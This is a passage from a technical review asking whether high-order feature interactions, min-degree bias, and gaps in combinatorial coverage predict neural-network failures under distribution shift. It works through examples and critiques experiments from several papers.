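In these cases, the training data contained at least a few examples that contradicted the shortcut. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) remove such examples altogether in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. Each input is a combination of $\pm1$ values, and the network trains on every combination outside an "unseen domain" and is tested on those inside it. The training data is plentiful and free of noise, so the network fits it almost perfectly. Many functions fit the data this well, so performance on the unseen domain depends on which of them training finds.

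Their answer is the min-degree interpolator. Among the functions that match all the training data, called interpolators, it is the one with the least variance at the highest order. The variance at the next order down breaks any tie, and so on. This rule selects exactly one interpolator.

Suppose the task is the majority vote of three from the start of this report, $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote $-1$ in the training data. Then $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)=0$ throughout training, so we can add any multiple of this product without affecting the fit. Adding $\tfrac12x_3(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ cancels the three-way term and gives the min-degree interpolator:

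$$\tfrac12\big(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3\big).$$

| Votes of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | In training? | Majority | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $+1$ | Yes | $1$ | $1$ |
| One of each | Yes | $x_3$ | $x_3$ |
| Both $-1$ | No | $-1$ | $2x_3-1$ |

The model outputs 1 and $-3$ on the two unseen cases, but the correct value for both is $-1$. The squared error is therefore 4 in each case. If the sign of the output decides the vote, only the output of 1 gives the wrong vote.

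The two functions have identical indices on the training distribution because they are identical there. Over uniform inputs, the interpolator has variance 1.5 at order one and 0.5 at order two, so its mean dimension is 1.25. The true majority has a mean dimension of 1.5. Choosing the function with the lower mean dimension, or the lower highest order, would therefore select the interpolator, which is the one that fails.

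Mean dimension can also rise. If the truth is $2x_3+x_1x_2x_3$ and the same combination is missing, the min-degree interpolator is $x_3+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$. Its highest order is two instead of three, but its mean dimension is 1.67, compared with 1.4 for the truth.

### The theorems and the transformer experiments

Abbe and colleagues prove the result for random features models, which are networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. Each random feature contains only a little of any high-order term, with a typical squared coefficient of about $d^{-k}$ at order $k$. Building such a term therefore takes large weights, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest weights. In effect it minimises

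$$\sum_S d^{|S|}\,\hat g(S)^2,$$

where $\hat g(S)$ is the coefficient of the product over $S$. With 15 inputs, and treating the unknown constants as 1, this cost is 855 for the true majority and 135 for the interpolator above. As $d$ grows with the task held fixed, the highest order comes to outweigh everything else.

Two further theorems concern linear networks, which can represent only additive functions of $\pm1$ inputs. Suppose the target is $x_1+x_2$ but $x_1$ is always $+1$ in training. If the initial weights are small enough, the network learns approximately $1+x_2$. (For fully connected networks, the proof covers two layers and needs a condition on the initial weights.) When $x_1$ becomes $-1$, the prediction is off by about 2. Both the task and the model are additive, and the failure comes entirely from $x_1$, yet the total index of $x_1$ in the learned model is about zero. An engineer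 who ranked inputs by index would put $x_1$ last, which is a serious problem for version (b), the claim that the indices show which inputs will cause a model to fail.

There is no such proof for transformers, so Abbe and colleagues tested them. They used 15 inputs and the target $x_1x_2$, and left out every case in which both relevant inputs were $-1$. The transformer learned something very close to $x_1+x_2-1$, the additive function from the previous section that fits everything except the missing case. It also learned the min-degree interpolator almost exactly for the majority vote with 37 irrelevant inputs added. None of the four types of network they tried recovered the true majority.

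Another target was a sum of 15 three-way products arranged in a ring, with one combination of three inputs missing. The transformer replaced only the product that the gap affected and kept the other 14, so the bias isn't a general inability to learn interactions. Penalizing changes in the output when the inputs were reordered restored most of the lost product and cut the test error from 8.14 to 0.95.

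### Where the bias weakens

Some networks learn a mixture of the true function and its low-order substitute. In ordinary fully connected networks, the share of the true function rose with the learning rate but stayed below one half at every rate where training worked.

The theorem for random features requires a sparse target, one that depends on few of the inputs. When there were only four inputs and the target was their product, the transformer almost recovered it even though one of the four never varied in training. Adding a few irrelevant inputs restored the bias.

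The transformers so far could attend to all the inputs at once, but language models commonly use causal attention, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. When Abbe and colleagues switched to causal attention and removed the position information, the result depended on where the relevant inputs stood. They tested eight placements of a two-way product with one input frozen. In two, the model learned a roughly equal mixture of the true function and the min-degree substitute. In the other six, it learned mostly or entirely the substitute. Restoring the position information brought back the min-degree bias in nearly all cases.

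Inputs with more than two values change the picture further. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer on $x_1x_2$ with inputs of $-1$, 0 or 1, always setting at least one of the two to 1. The additive function $x_1+x_2-1$ still fits, but the transformer learned approximately

$$\tfrac12\big(x_1(1-x_1)+x_2(1-x_2)+x_1x_2(1+x_1x_2)\big).$$

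This polynomial has degree four, but its interaction order is only two because it has two inputs. On these values it equals the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its squared error averages 1.5 over the four unseen combinations, while the additive function's would average 6.25, so departing from the simplest rule helped here. Pushkin and colleagues also prove that random features models keep the bias when the values are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, of which $\pm1$ is the two-valued case. Most real data are not coded this way, and what determines a transformer's choice in general is still an open question.

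### Longer inputs

The same bias helps explain why networks often fail at length generalisation, which means solving problems longer than those they trained on. One such problem is computing the product of four inputs, each $1$ or $-1$, where length is the number of inputs equal to $-1$. If training includes only lengths zero and one, the additive function $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4-3$ fits every training example, although its mean dimension is 1 and the product's is 4. When all four inputs are $-1$, the additive function gives $-7$ instead of the correct answer, 1.

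For a product of $k$ inputs and training lengths up to $r<k$, Abbe and colleagues show that the min-degree interpolator's mean squared error over all inputs exceeds $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. With 15 inputs and lengths up to six, this bound is about nine million, even though every correct answer is $1$ or $-1$. A fully connected network trained under similar limits didn't follow the interpolator exactly, but the shorter its training examples were, the less it learned of the 15-way product and the more it relied on low-order terms.

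The network's design can help if it suits the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that this match is necessary, because no learner does better than another if every way of extending the training data to longer inputs is equally likely. They then analyse simplified attention models, in which the weight given to a symbol depends only on position. A model with separate weights for each position learns nothing about positions that were not used in training. A model that shares weights between all pairs of positions the same distance apart can handle longer inputs, provided the task involves only distances that occurred in training. Both models learn the lowest-degree fit, but degree is defined by each model's own building blocks, so the order that matters to the network need not be the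 interaction order in the raw inputs.

Chen and colleagues used this idea to design a position encoding based on distance from markers such as the equals sign. A transformer with this encoding, trained to copy strings of up to five symbols, also copied strings of six to ten, which a transformer with ordinary relative positions could not do. They also note that even a few long training examples can make a large difference, because they may rule out the overly simple fit.

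### The amended claim

The majority example and Dong and Ma's simulation both fit an amended version of (a), in which the danger is a gap between the order the task needs and the order the model learned, rather than high-order terms themselves. In the majority example, the task needed a high-order term that the model lacked. In Dong and Ma's simulation, the target was additive, and the network that was free to learn interactions did worse under shift.

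The gap must account for which inputs are involved, because the bird classifier and the correct rule are both of order one but use different features. One would apply the functional ANOVA to the difference between the model and the correct answers, and look for terms that are small or invisible in the training data but could grow after a shift. If the task is known to be additive, every interaction in the model belongs to that difference, so a large share of variance at high orders is a reason for concern. Without that knowledge, a low share doesn't indicate that the model will work after a shift.

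The model's indices alone cannot show the gap. Suppose the voting rule really were $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$. A network that learned this function from the same training data would make no errors on the unseen cases, but its indices would be the same as the failing network's under any distribution. Distinguishing the two situations requires information about the task. One labelled example of the missing combination would be enough. Knowing that all three voters count equally would also help, because the unseen votes $(-1,-1,+1)$ are a reordering of $(-1,+1,-1)$, for which the training data give the answer $-1$.

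## Do models that rely on high-order combinations fare worse in experiments?

Researchers have trained networks that differ in how much they rely on interactions and compared their errors. In most of these experiments, the networks with more high-order interactions did worse. But the errors came mainly from overfitting or from inputs the researchers had altered, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about natural distribution shift.

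### Interactions learned from noise

A network can learn interactions that don't exist. In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) trained networks on 1,500 generated examples with 25 random features and a target that was pure noise. They measured the variance at each order with trees of increasing depth, the method described earlier, and found that the networks had learned spurious effects, including high-order interactions.

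High-order interactions are easy to learn by mistake because there are so many of them. With 25 features there are 300 pairs, 2,300 triples and 12,650 sets of four, and some will match the noise in 1,500 examples by chance. Lengerich and colleagues also used targets that combined noise with a real effect of one, two or three features, and found that networks still overfitted heavily by relying on high-order interactions.

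The tree method can overstate the high-order share. On networks with known interactions, it did so when the trees were trained on only 100 samples, and it became more accurate with 1,000 and 10,000.

Dropout is a common remedy for overfitting. During training, it sets each input, or each unit inside the network, to zero with probability $p$. A product of $k$ inputs survives only if dropout spares all $k$ of them, so its average over many random deletions is

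$$(1-p)^k\,x_1x_2\cdots x_k.$$

With $p=0.5$, half of a one-variable effect remains but only a sixteenth of a four-way product. (Lengerich and colleagues write 12.5% for the four-way product, but their formula gives 6.25%.) For effects that are not products, the formula has an extra term that averages to zero over the inputs. The factor is the same as the $\rho^k$ in the earlier noise-stability formula, with $\rho=1-p$, because setting a $\pm1$ input to zero in a polynomial has the same average effect as redrawing it.

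Dropout also slows the learning of an order-$k$ effect by this factor. Lengerich and colleagues argue that this balances the growth in the number of possible interactions as $k$ increases. The balance is only rough, since with 25 features and $p=0.5$, the number of possible order-$k$ interactions multiplied by the factor rises until $k=8$.

In the experiment with pure noise, more dropout made the spurious effects smaller and moved the remaining variance towards low orders. In networks with 128 units per layer instead of 32, dropout inside the network had little effect on the interactions, but dropout on the inputs still worked. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced interactions only modestly unless it was so strong that the networks gave the same output for every input.

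### Mean dimension and overfitting

*The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (Demyanenko et al.) studies how interactions change with network size. As a network grows, its test error often rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit all its training data.

They measured each network's Boolean mean dimension, which is its mean dimension when each input is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Measuring it requires no training or test data. The Boolean mean dimension peaked at about the same network size as the test error, both in two kinds of small network trained on handwritten digits and in a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In some of these experiments they deliberately mislabelled part of the training data (15% for the ResNet). The peak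 in test error can be hard to see without wrong labels to overfit.

These networks differed in size as well as in mean dimension. In another experiment, Demyanenko and colleagues kept the architecture and the final training data fixed. They trained a network first on random labels, which pushes it towards a poor solution, and then on the correct ones. The longer they trained it on random labels, the higher the final mean dimension and test error were.

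The choice of input distribution made little difference to the pattern. The peak stayed at the same network size with inputs drawn from a normal distribution, a uniform one, or the pixel values in the training images. This matters because mean dimension depends on the input distribution, so results from coin flips might not apply to images.

Boolean mean dimension could therefore be a useful warning of overfitting when no test data are available. Version (a) requires it to add something to what we learn from a network's accuracy on familiar data, and these experiments don't show that it does. The networks with high mean dimension were usually less accurate before any shift.

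### Which interactions recur in a second network

A more detailed approach is to check whether each interaction reappears in a network trained on other data. Quanshi Zhang, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and colleagues have developed a method for this. They divide an input into parts, such as patches of a picture or words of a sentence, and replace some parts with a neutral baseline. They then express the network's output as a sum of AND effects, which require all their parts to be visible, and OR effects, which require at least one.

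The order of an effect is the number of parts it involves. This is closer to interaction order than context size is, but each effect describes a single input and is measured against a baseline instead of an average over a distribution. An OR effect also contains lower-order effects, because "$a$ or $b$" equals $a+b-ab$ when $a$ and $b$ are 1 if visible and 0 if hidden.

*Technical Report* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed training a second network on the test data and counting an interaction as generalisable if it is strong and has the same sign in both networks. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) made this comparison between two VGG-16 image networks, each trained on half of the Tiny-ImageNet training set. More than 70% of the first-order effect recurred in the second network, compared with 32.75%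 of the sixth-order effect.

The same network relied mainly on first- and second-order interactions after eight passes through the data. Medium- and high-order interactions grew later, as the network began to overfit. He et al. describe a similar sequence, in which training first removes the initial random interactions, then adds simple ones, and finally adds complex ones that seldom transfer.

Low-order interactions also recur more often in other experiments. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) compares interactions on training examples with those on test examples in three image networks and a small language model, and finds that they are less similar at higher orders. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) finds that separately trained networks share more of their low-order interactions than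 their high-order ones.

Part of the decline with order may come from how the effects are calculated. In the basic formula, a first-order effect is the difference between two outputs, while a sixth-order effect adds and subtracts 64 outputs. If two networks differ by independent noise of equal size on every masked input, the noise is about 5.7 times as large in sixth-order effects as in first-order ones. So even a small general disagreement between networks would make high-order effects recur less often.

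The order of an effect also depends on the size of the parts treated as inputs. Zhang and colleagues used ten blocks of an early layer of the image network as inputs. Each block depends on many pixels, so a "first-order" effect of one block can involve a complicated combination of pixels.

A more basic problem for our purposes is that both halves of the training set come from the same distribution, so an interaction or a single-feature effect can recur in both networks and still fail under shift. If most waterbirds in both halves were on water, both networks could learn to identify waterbirds by the water and fail on ducks in dry pens. The comparison would count this shortcut as generalisable.

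The spurious interactions may also be concentrated at medium orders. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disturbed networks by training them until they overfitted, adding random noise to their parameters, or making adversarial changes to their inputs. In each case, the new interactions were strongest at medium orders. We would expect this if noise adds a similar amount to every possible interaction. An input with ten parts has 10 possible interactions of order one, 252 of order five and one of order ten, so the total would peak at order five.

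This is compatible with the lower recurrence at high orders, because real high-order interactions may be even rarer than spurious ones. But it means the amount of variance at the highest orders may not be the best sign of overfitting. Cheng and colleagues also note that their theory describes a general trend and can't show whether any particular interaction will generalise.

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) goes further and suggests that too many high-order interactions on a single input are a sign of poor generalisation on that input, even if the network is confident in its answer. This sign would be useful for predicting failures because it requires no label. However, the suggestion is based on the finding that high-order interactions generalise less well overall. A separate test would be needed to show that they identify the inputs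 a network gets wrong, and another to show that they do so on shifted data.

### Networks trained to favour small or large contexts

The experiments so far mostly observed interactions as a by-product of training. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to control them directly in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. They use "order" to mean context size, the number of other inputs present when measuring the interaction between two inputs.

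They started from the change in a network's output when the visible part of an input grows from one size to another. One extra training objective rewarded the network for classifying correctly from this change alone, and another penalised confident predictions from the change. They trained what they call low-order networks by penalising interactions in contexts containing more than 70% of the inputs, and high-order networks by penalising those in contexts containing up to half of the inputs.

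The results for AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 are below. The loss measures error and takes the model's confidence into account, and the gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

| Training | Training loss | Loss gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours small contexts | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.477 |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.584 |
| Favours large contexts | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.765 |

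The gaps were in the same order for VGG-16 and on the larger Tiny-ImageNet data set. Favouring small contexts reduced the gap by 0.196 compared with normal training, but 0.089 of this came from a worse fit to the training data, so the reduction overstates the benefit.

Deng and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on two tabular data sets, Census and Commercial. The networks favouring large contexts fitted the training data almost perfectly and overfitted severely, but all the network types had similar final test accuracies. A network can have a much higher test loss at the same accuracy if it is more confident when it is wrong. A higher loss of this kind makes the network's probabilities less reliable, but it is weaker support for version (a), which is about accuracy.

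A further difficulty is that a network can favour small contexts and still have many high-order terms. If the interaction strength falls as the context grows, the network must contain terms with three or more inputs that partly cancel the pairwise ones.

For example, suppose three fair coins all show $+1$, and compare $x_1x_2$ with $x_1x_2-x_1x_2x_3$. In the first function, the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 whether or not we know $x_3$. In the second, it is 1 when $x_3$ is unknown and 0 when $x_3$ is known. The second function is "low-order" by context size, yet its mean dimension is 2.5, compared with 2 for the first. Deng and colleagues showed that changing how a network responds to partial inputs can change how much it overfits, but they didn't show which network has more variance at high interaction orders.

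### When the task needs interactions

If high-order interactions were harmful in themselves, suppressing them should help on every task. Lengerich and colleagues tested this with posts from 20 online discussion groups, where the task is to identify the group. They added one, two or three random features between 0 and 1, and a 21st class that was correct whenever all the added features were above 0.5. Dropout suppresses high-order interactions, so it should help less when the new class depends on more features.

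The reported best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three, but the evidence for this trend is weak. With three features, accuracy was 41% at both 0.125 and 0.25, and the paper's table marks 0.25 as the best rate. With two, accuracy was 40% at both 0.25 and 0.375. These accuracies varied by one to three percentage points between repetitions.

The new class also depends less on high-order terms than it seems to. The rule that three independent features must all exceed 0.5 has seven ANOVA terms of equal variance: three for single features, three for pairs and one for all three together. The three-way term therefore accounts for only a seventh of the rule's variance, and the rule's mean dimension is about 1.71. A network without the three-way term could still learn much of the rule.

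A better example is Lengerich and colleagues' experiment on demand for hire bikes in New York. Demand depends jointly on variables such as the hour and the day of the week, and the data contain real second- and third-order interactions. Networks did best on test data with no dropout and worse with high dropout rates. This fits the amended version of (a), in which the danger is a mismatch between the model and the task.

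Even when the task is additive, the model with the lowest mean dimension may not be the best. Demyanenko and colleagues analysed a random features model whose training labels were the signs of a weighted sum of the inputs. The sum itself has a mean dimension of 1. They varied the size of the model and the strength of a penalty on large weights.

A very strong penalty lowered the mean dimension but gave poor predictions. With the best penalty for each size, test error fell steadily as the model grew, while the mean dimension rose to a peak and then declined towards 1. This happened because the model builds its predictions from nonlinear features that don't match the simple rule. With too few of these features, it needs large weights to fit the data, which make it more sensitive to changes in the inputs. Minimising mean dimension would have ruled out some of the models that predicted best for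 their size.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Disturbing the inputs comes closer to distribution shift than testing on new data from the same distribution. Demyanenko and colleagues took images of digits that a network had classified correctly and flipped randomly chosen pixels between dark and light until the network's answer changed. Networks with a higher Boolean mean dimension changed their answers after fewer flips, and those at the peak of mean dimension were the least robust.

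The disturbance is more like a faulty camera sensor than the adversarial attack the paper describes, because no one searched for the most harmful pixels. The paper calculates the mean dimension in much the same way, by flipping one input at a time, so we would expect the two measures to agree. The new finding is that sensitivity measured on meaningless coin-flip patterns carries over to real digits.

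Deng and colleagues tested their networks with actual attacks, which searched for the most harmful changes within a fixed limit for each feature. The eight-layer networks had these accuracies after the attack.

| Training | Census | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Favours small contexts | 44.65% | 28.86% |
| Normal | 39.33% | 25.92% |
| Favours medium contexts | 18.10% | 22.55% |
| Favours large contexts | 2.02% | 20.58% |

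The network favouring large contexts failed almost completely on Census, but it was only about five percentage points behind the normal network on Commercial. The attack could change each feature by up to 0.6 on Census, compared with 0.2 on Commercial, so the two results are not directly comparable. The network favouring small contexts was only about five points more robust than the normal one on Census and three points on Commercial. Most of the effect therefore came from suppressing small contexts, which Deng and colleagues did by training the network not to make confident predictions from half of its inputs or fewer.

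An additive model can also be highly vulnerable to attack. Suppose a model adds up 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.1. Its output has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who raises every feature by only 0.2 moves the output by 2. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, moving the output by about 0.2. The model's mean dimension is 1, so interactions do not cause this vulnerability.

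Deng and colleagues also hid parts of test pictures, either at random or only around the edges. Networks favouring large contexts were much more accurate when only the edges were hidden than when the gaps were scattered. Networks favouring small contexts did about as well with scattered gaps, and sometimes better. This is perhaps the closest of their experiments to natural shift, because things are also partly hidden in real scenes, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. But they used it to measure how much each network relied on a picture's overall layout, not to compare how much accuracy the networks lost from the same disturbance.

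### Evidence on natural shift

Experiments that relate interaction order to accuracy under natural shift are hard to find. The most relevant work uses tabular data, where features have clear meanings and it is easy to limit a model to particular interactions.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares models on 15 classification tasks with real shifts. Across all models and tasks, accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data had a correlation of 0.81. A measure of interactions would therefore have to improve on predictions made from accuracy on familiar data alone. Otherwise, it could easily appear to predict failure only because it identifies models that were worse from the start, as Boolean mean dimension does near the interpolation threshold.

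No model in *TableShift* consistently outperformed XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three widely used programs that combine decision trees and can represent high-order interactions. This counts against the idea that just being able to represent such interactions makes a model less robust. However, a model may use few of the interactions it can represent, and Lengerich and colleagues note that XGBoost often needs only a few interactions to win prediction competitions. *TableShift* compares overall accuracy, which doesn't measure how much these models relied on interactions in its tasks.

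The benchmark also shows why the size of the drop in accuracy can mislead. Methods designed to improve robustness made the drop from familiar to shifted data smaller, but only by lowering accuracy on the familiar data. An additive model that missed a real interaction and was equally inaccurate everywhere would also have a small drop, as well as a low mean dimension, but it would still be a poor choice.

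The size of the gap was also correlated with how much the proportions of the correct labels changed, which is a property of the new data that we can't determine from a model's indices. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests nine networks pre-trained to make predictions on new tables, including several versions of TabPFN. All nine did worse on shifted data, and the gap again varied with the type of shift, from 0.003 to 0.060. As in *TableShift*, the models that did better on familiar data tended to do better on shifted data.

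Šola and colleagues' comparison of additive and ordinary networks, described earlier, is more direct, but they created the shift themselves by choosing which rows of real data to train on.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) studies GA2Ms, which are additive models with selected pairwise terms. It calls the question of whether interpretable models generalise differently from black boxes under shift "largely unanswered", and notes that *TableShift* concentrates on deep networks and general-purpose robustness methods. Comparing GA2Ms with unrestricted tree ensembles would be relevant to version (a), since a GA2M has no terms above order two. But a difference in accuracy would be hard to attribute to interaction order alone, because GA2Ms often also learn smoother functions. Comparing tree ensembles that differ only in maximum tree depth would isolate the effect of interaction order better.

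## Do combinations missing from the training data predict errors?

Some of the failures described so far happened on combinations missing from the training data. In the majority vote example, voters 1 and 2 never both voted $-1$ during training. We can list such gaps without looking at the model. Software testers have counted combinations for decades, and researchers have recently adapted their methods to training data.

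### Combinatorial testing

Some software faults appear only when several settings coincide. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. They counted how many conditions triggered each failure in a large NASA data system and compared their counts with earlier studies of other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. These counts may be somewhat low, because another 233 device recalls didn't describe the failure well enough to count its conditions, and failures with many conditions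 are probably the hardest to describe.

NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule. If it holds, testers don't need to try every combination of input values. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has $10^{20}$ combinations but only 19,000 pairs of values, and each test checks 190 of these pairs. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values of any $t$ inputs at least once. Covering every pair for this device takes at least 100 tests, and one tool does it with 180. Covering every combination of values of any four inputs takes about 20,000.

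For ordinary software, the share of value combinations that a set of tests covers predicts how well the set detects faults. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects.

### Coverage of a data set

The same counting works for training data if we treat features or operating conditions as the factors and divide continuous ones into bins. Let $A$ be the training data, $A^t$ the set of $t$-way combinations that occur in it, and $U^t$ the set of all $t$-way combinations that are possible. The $t$-way coverage of $A$ is $|A^t|/|U^t|$. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a second measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, which compares the training data with data $B$ from actual use:

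$$\frac{|B^t\setminus A^t|}{|B^t|}.$$

This is the share of the combinations met in use that are absent from training, so higher values are worse. For example, suppose a car's camera system has these kinds of journey in its data:

| Data | Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Clear | Day | City |
| Training | Clear | Day | Motorway |
| Training | Clear | Night | City |
| Training | Fog | Day | Motorway |
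| Use | Clear | Day | City |
| Use | Clear | Night | Motorway |
| Use | Fog | Night | Motorway |

The training data contain every individual value and 9 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so the 2-way coverage is 75%. The missing pairs are fog at night, fog in the city and night on the motorway. The 3-way coverage is 50%, because the data contain 4 of the 8 possible triples.

The journeys in use contain eight different pairs, and two of them, fog at night and night on the motorway, are missing from training. The set difference is therefore 2/8, or 25%, for pairs, and 2/3, or 67%, for triples. With many factors and a large $t$, nearly every new case contains some combination that never occurred in training, so the set difference depends heavily on $t$.

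### Do the gaps go with errors?

Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, tested the measure on a natural shift between two regions. They trained a network to detect planes in satellite images of Southern California. It was 98% accurate on other images from the same region but 92% accurate on images of Northern California. Of the 67 combinations in the northern images, eight (12%) were missing from the southern ones. Of the 60 combinations in the southern images, one (2%) was missing from the northern ones, and a network trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy in the south.

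This fits the hypothesis, but it comes from only one pair of regions. Each "two-way" combination also pairs one colour property of the image, such as its average brightness, with the correct label, so a missing combination might be "a plane in a very bright image". We can therefore learn little from this measure about interactions between inputs, and it requires labels for the new images.

Ahamed and colleagues also added northern images whose combinations were missing from the training data. With 395 such images added, accuracy in the north rose to 96.5%, compared with 94.9% for the same number of random northern images. However, they removed the added images from the test set, so choosing images this way also made the test easier by taking out the least familiar ones.

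In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region in a compressed representation learned by another network. The last two columns give the network's accuracy on rotated images whose pairs of factor values all occurred in training, and on those with at least one new pair.

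| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in rotated images absent from training | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Accuracy, no new pair | Accuracy, some new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

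At every angle, the network did worse on images with a new pair than on other images. But the share of new pairs did not predict how accuracy changed between angles. The share was 7% at both 15° and 75°, while accuracy was 95% at 15° and 20% at 75°. Even at 90°, about two thirds of the errors were on images with no new pair. The results also depended on the choice of factors, since the correlation between coverage and accuracy disappeared without the learned regions.

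The share of training pairs absent from the rotated images did rise steadily as accuracy fell. But this reverse measure is a strange warning sign, because it can be high even when a model meets nothing new. If the car in the earlier example drove only in the city on clear days, six of the nine training pairs would be absent from its journeys.

### Six data sets and learned representations

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, tested the reverse measure on six data sets about wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale. They trained three kinds of classifier on each data set, then calculated the share of training combinations absent from the correctly classified test examples and the share absent from the incorrectly classified ones. The two shares differed in nearly every case,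 which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

Group size may explain much of this difference. On the car data, one classifier was 93% accurate, so each test set of about 346 cars had about 322 correct answers and 24 errors. A group of 24 cars will lack more of the training combinations than a group of 322, even if the errors occur at random. This would also explain why the difference tended to grow with accuracy. The difference was close to zero only for a classifier with 48% accuracy, where the two groups were almost equal in size.

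Cody and Freeman mainly asked whether coverage works better on learned representations than on the original features. They used metric learning, which transforms the features so that examples of different classes lie further apart. For each data set and each $t$ from two to four, they compared the best of three such methods with the original features. The learned representation gave a larger difference between the groups in ten of the 18 cases, a similar one in five, and a smaller one in three. The difference was larger at every $t$ for wine and the balance scale, and smaller at every $t$ for rice.

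Choosing the best of three methods favours the learned representations. Cody and Freeman also learned them from all the data, including the test labels, which gives them a further advantage. The training and test sets were random splits of the same data, so the study concerns ordinary test errors, not errors under distribution shift.

### Gaps in a set of tests

Combinations can be missing from a model's tests as well as from its training data. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. It altered the picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which gave 40 tests with a single change and 400 with a change to both. In one case, a model gave the right answer, "Black", when either the picture was slightly blurred or a few letters of the question were wrong, but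 answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

Two of the four models passed the original version and all 40 single tests on 540 and 658 questions, respectively. They still failed at least one joint test on 29% and 26% of these questions, although they failed only about one in 200 joint tests overall. Of the questions on which they passed all 25 joint tests with both changes at full strength, they failed another joint test on 14% and 11%.

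Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose 25 joint tests for each question. The table shows the percentage of the vulnerable questions each method found.

| Choice of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays had four factors, the type and strength of each of the two changes, and included every pair of values. They did better than random tests, but many failures occurred only with a particular combination of all four factors. Knowing which combinations had caused other models to fail was much more useful than covering all the pairs.

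### Rare combinations

Coverage counts a combination the same whether it occurs once in training or a thousand times. One test is often enough to reveal a fault in ordinary software, but a learned model can need more examples than coverage requires. Six examples can cover every pair of values of ten two-valued factors, but even an additive function of those factors has 11 unknown numbers, too many to learn from six examples.

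A classifier can fail even when its training data includes every combination. The bird classifier from earlier was trained on photographs of both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, so the zoo's photographs contain no new combinations. It still fails at the zoo because combinations that were rare in training are common there.

Blind-spot mass takes frequency into account. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, define it as the probability that a case in use belongs to a state with fewer than $\tau$ training examples:

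$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\}.$$

Here a state $x$ is a full combination of conditions, $P(x)$ is its probability in use, and $N_n(x)$ is how often it occurs among $n$ training examples. For $\tau=1$, the Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of states missing from the training data by dividing the number of states seen exactly once by $n$. If 1,000 training journeys include 30 states that occurred only once, about 3% of future journeys should be in states that never occurred in training. This assumes that future journeys come from the same distribution as the training journeys, so the method doesn't predict the effects of a shift.

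With $\tau=5$, Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% both for motion data from wrist sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. However, they calculated these figures from the observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, instead of from the Good–Turing estimate. The figures also depend on how finely one divides the states, and would reach 100% if every example had its own state.

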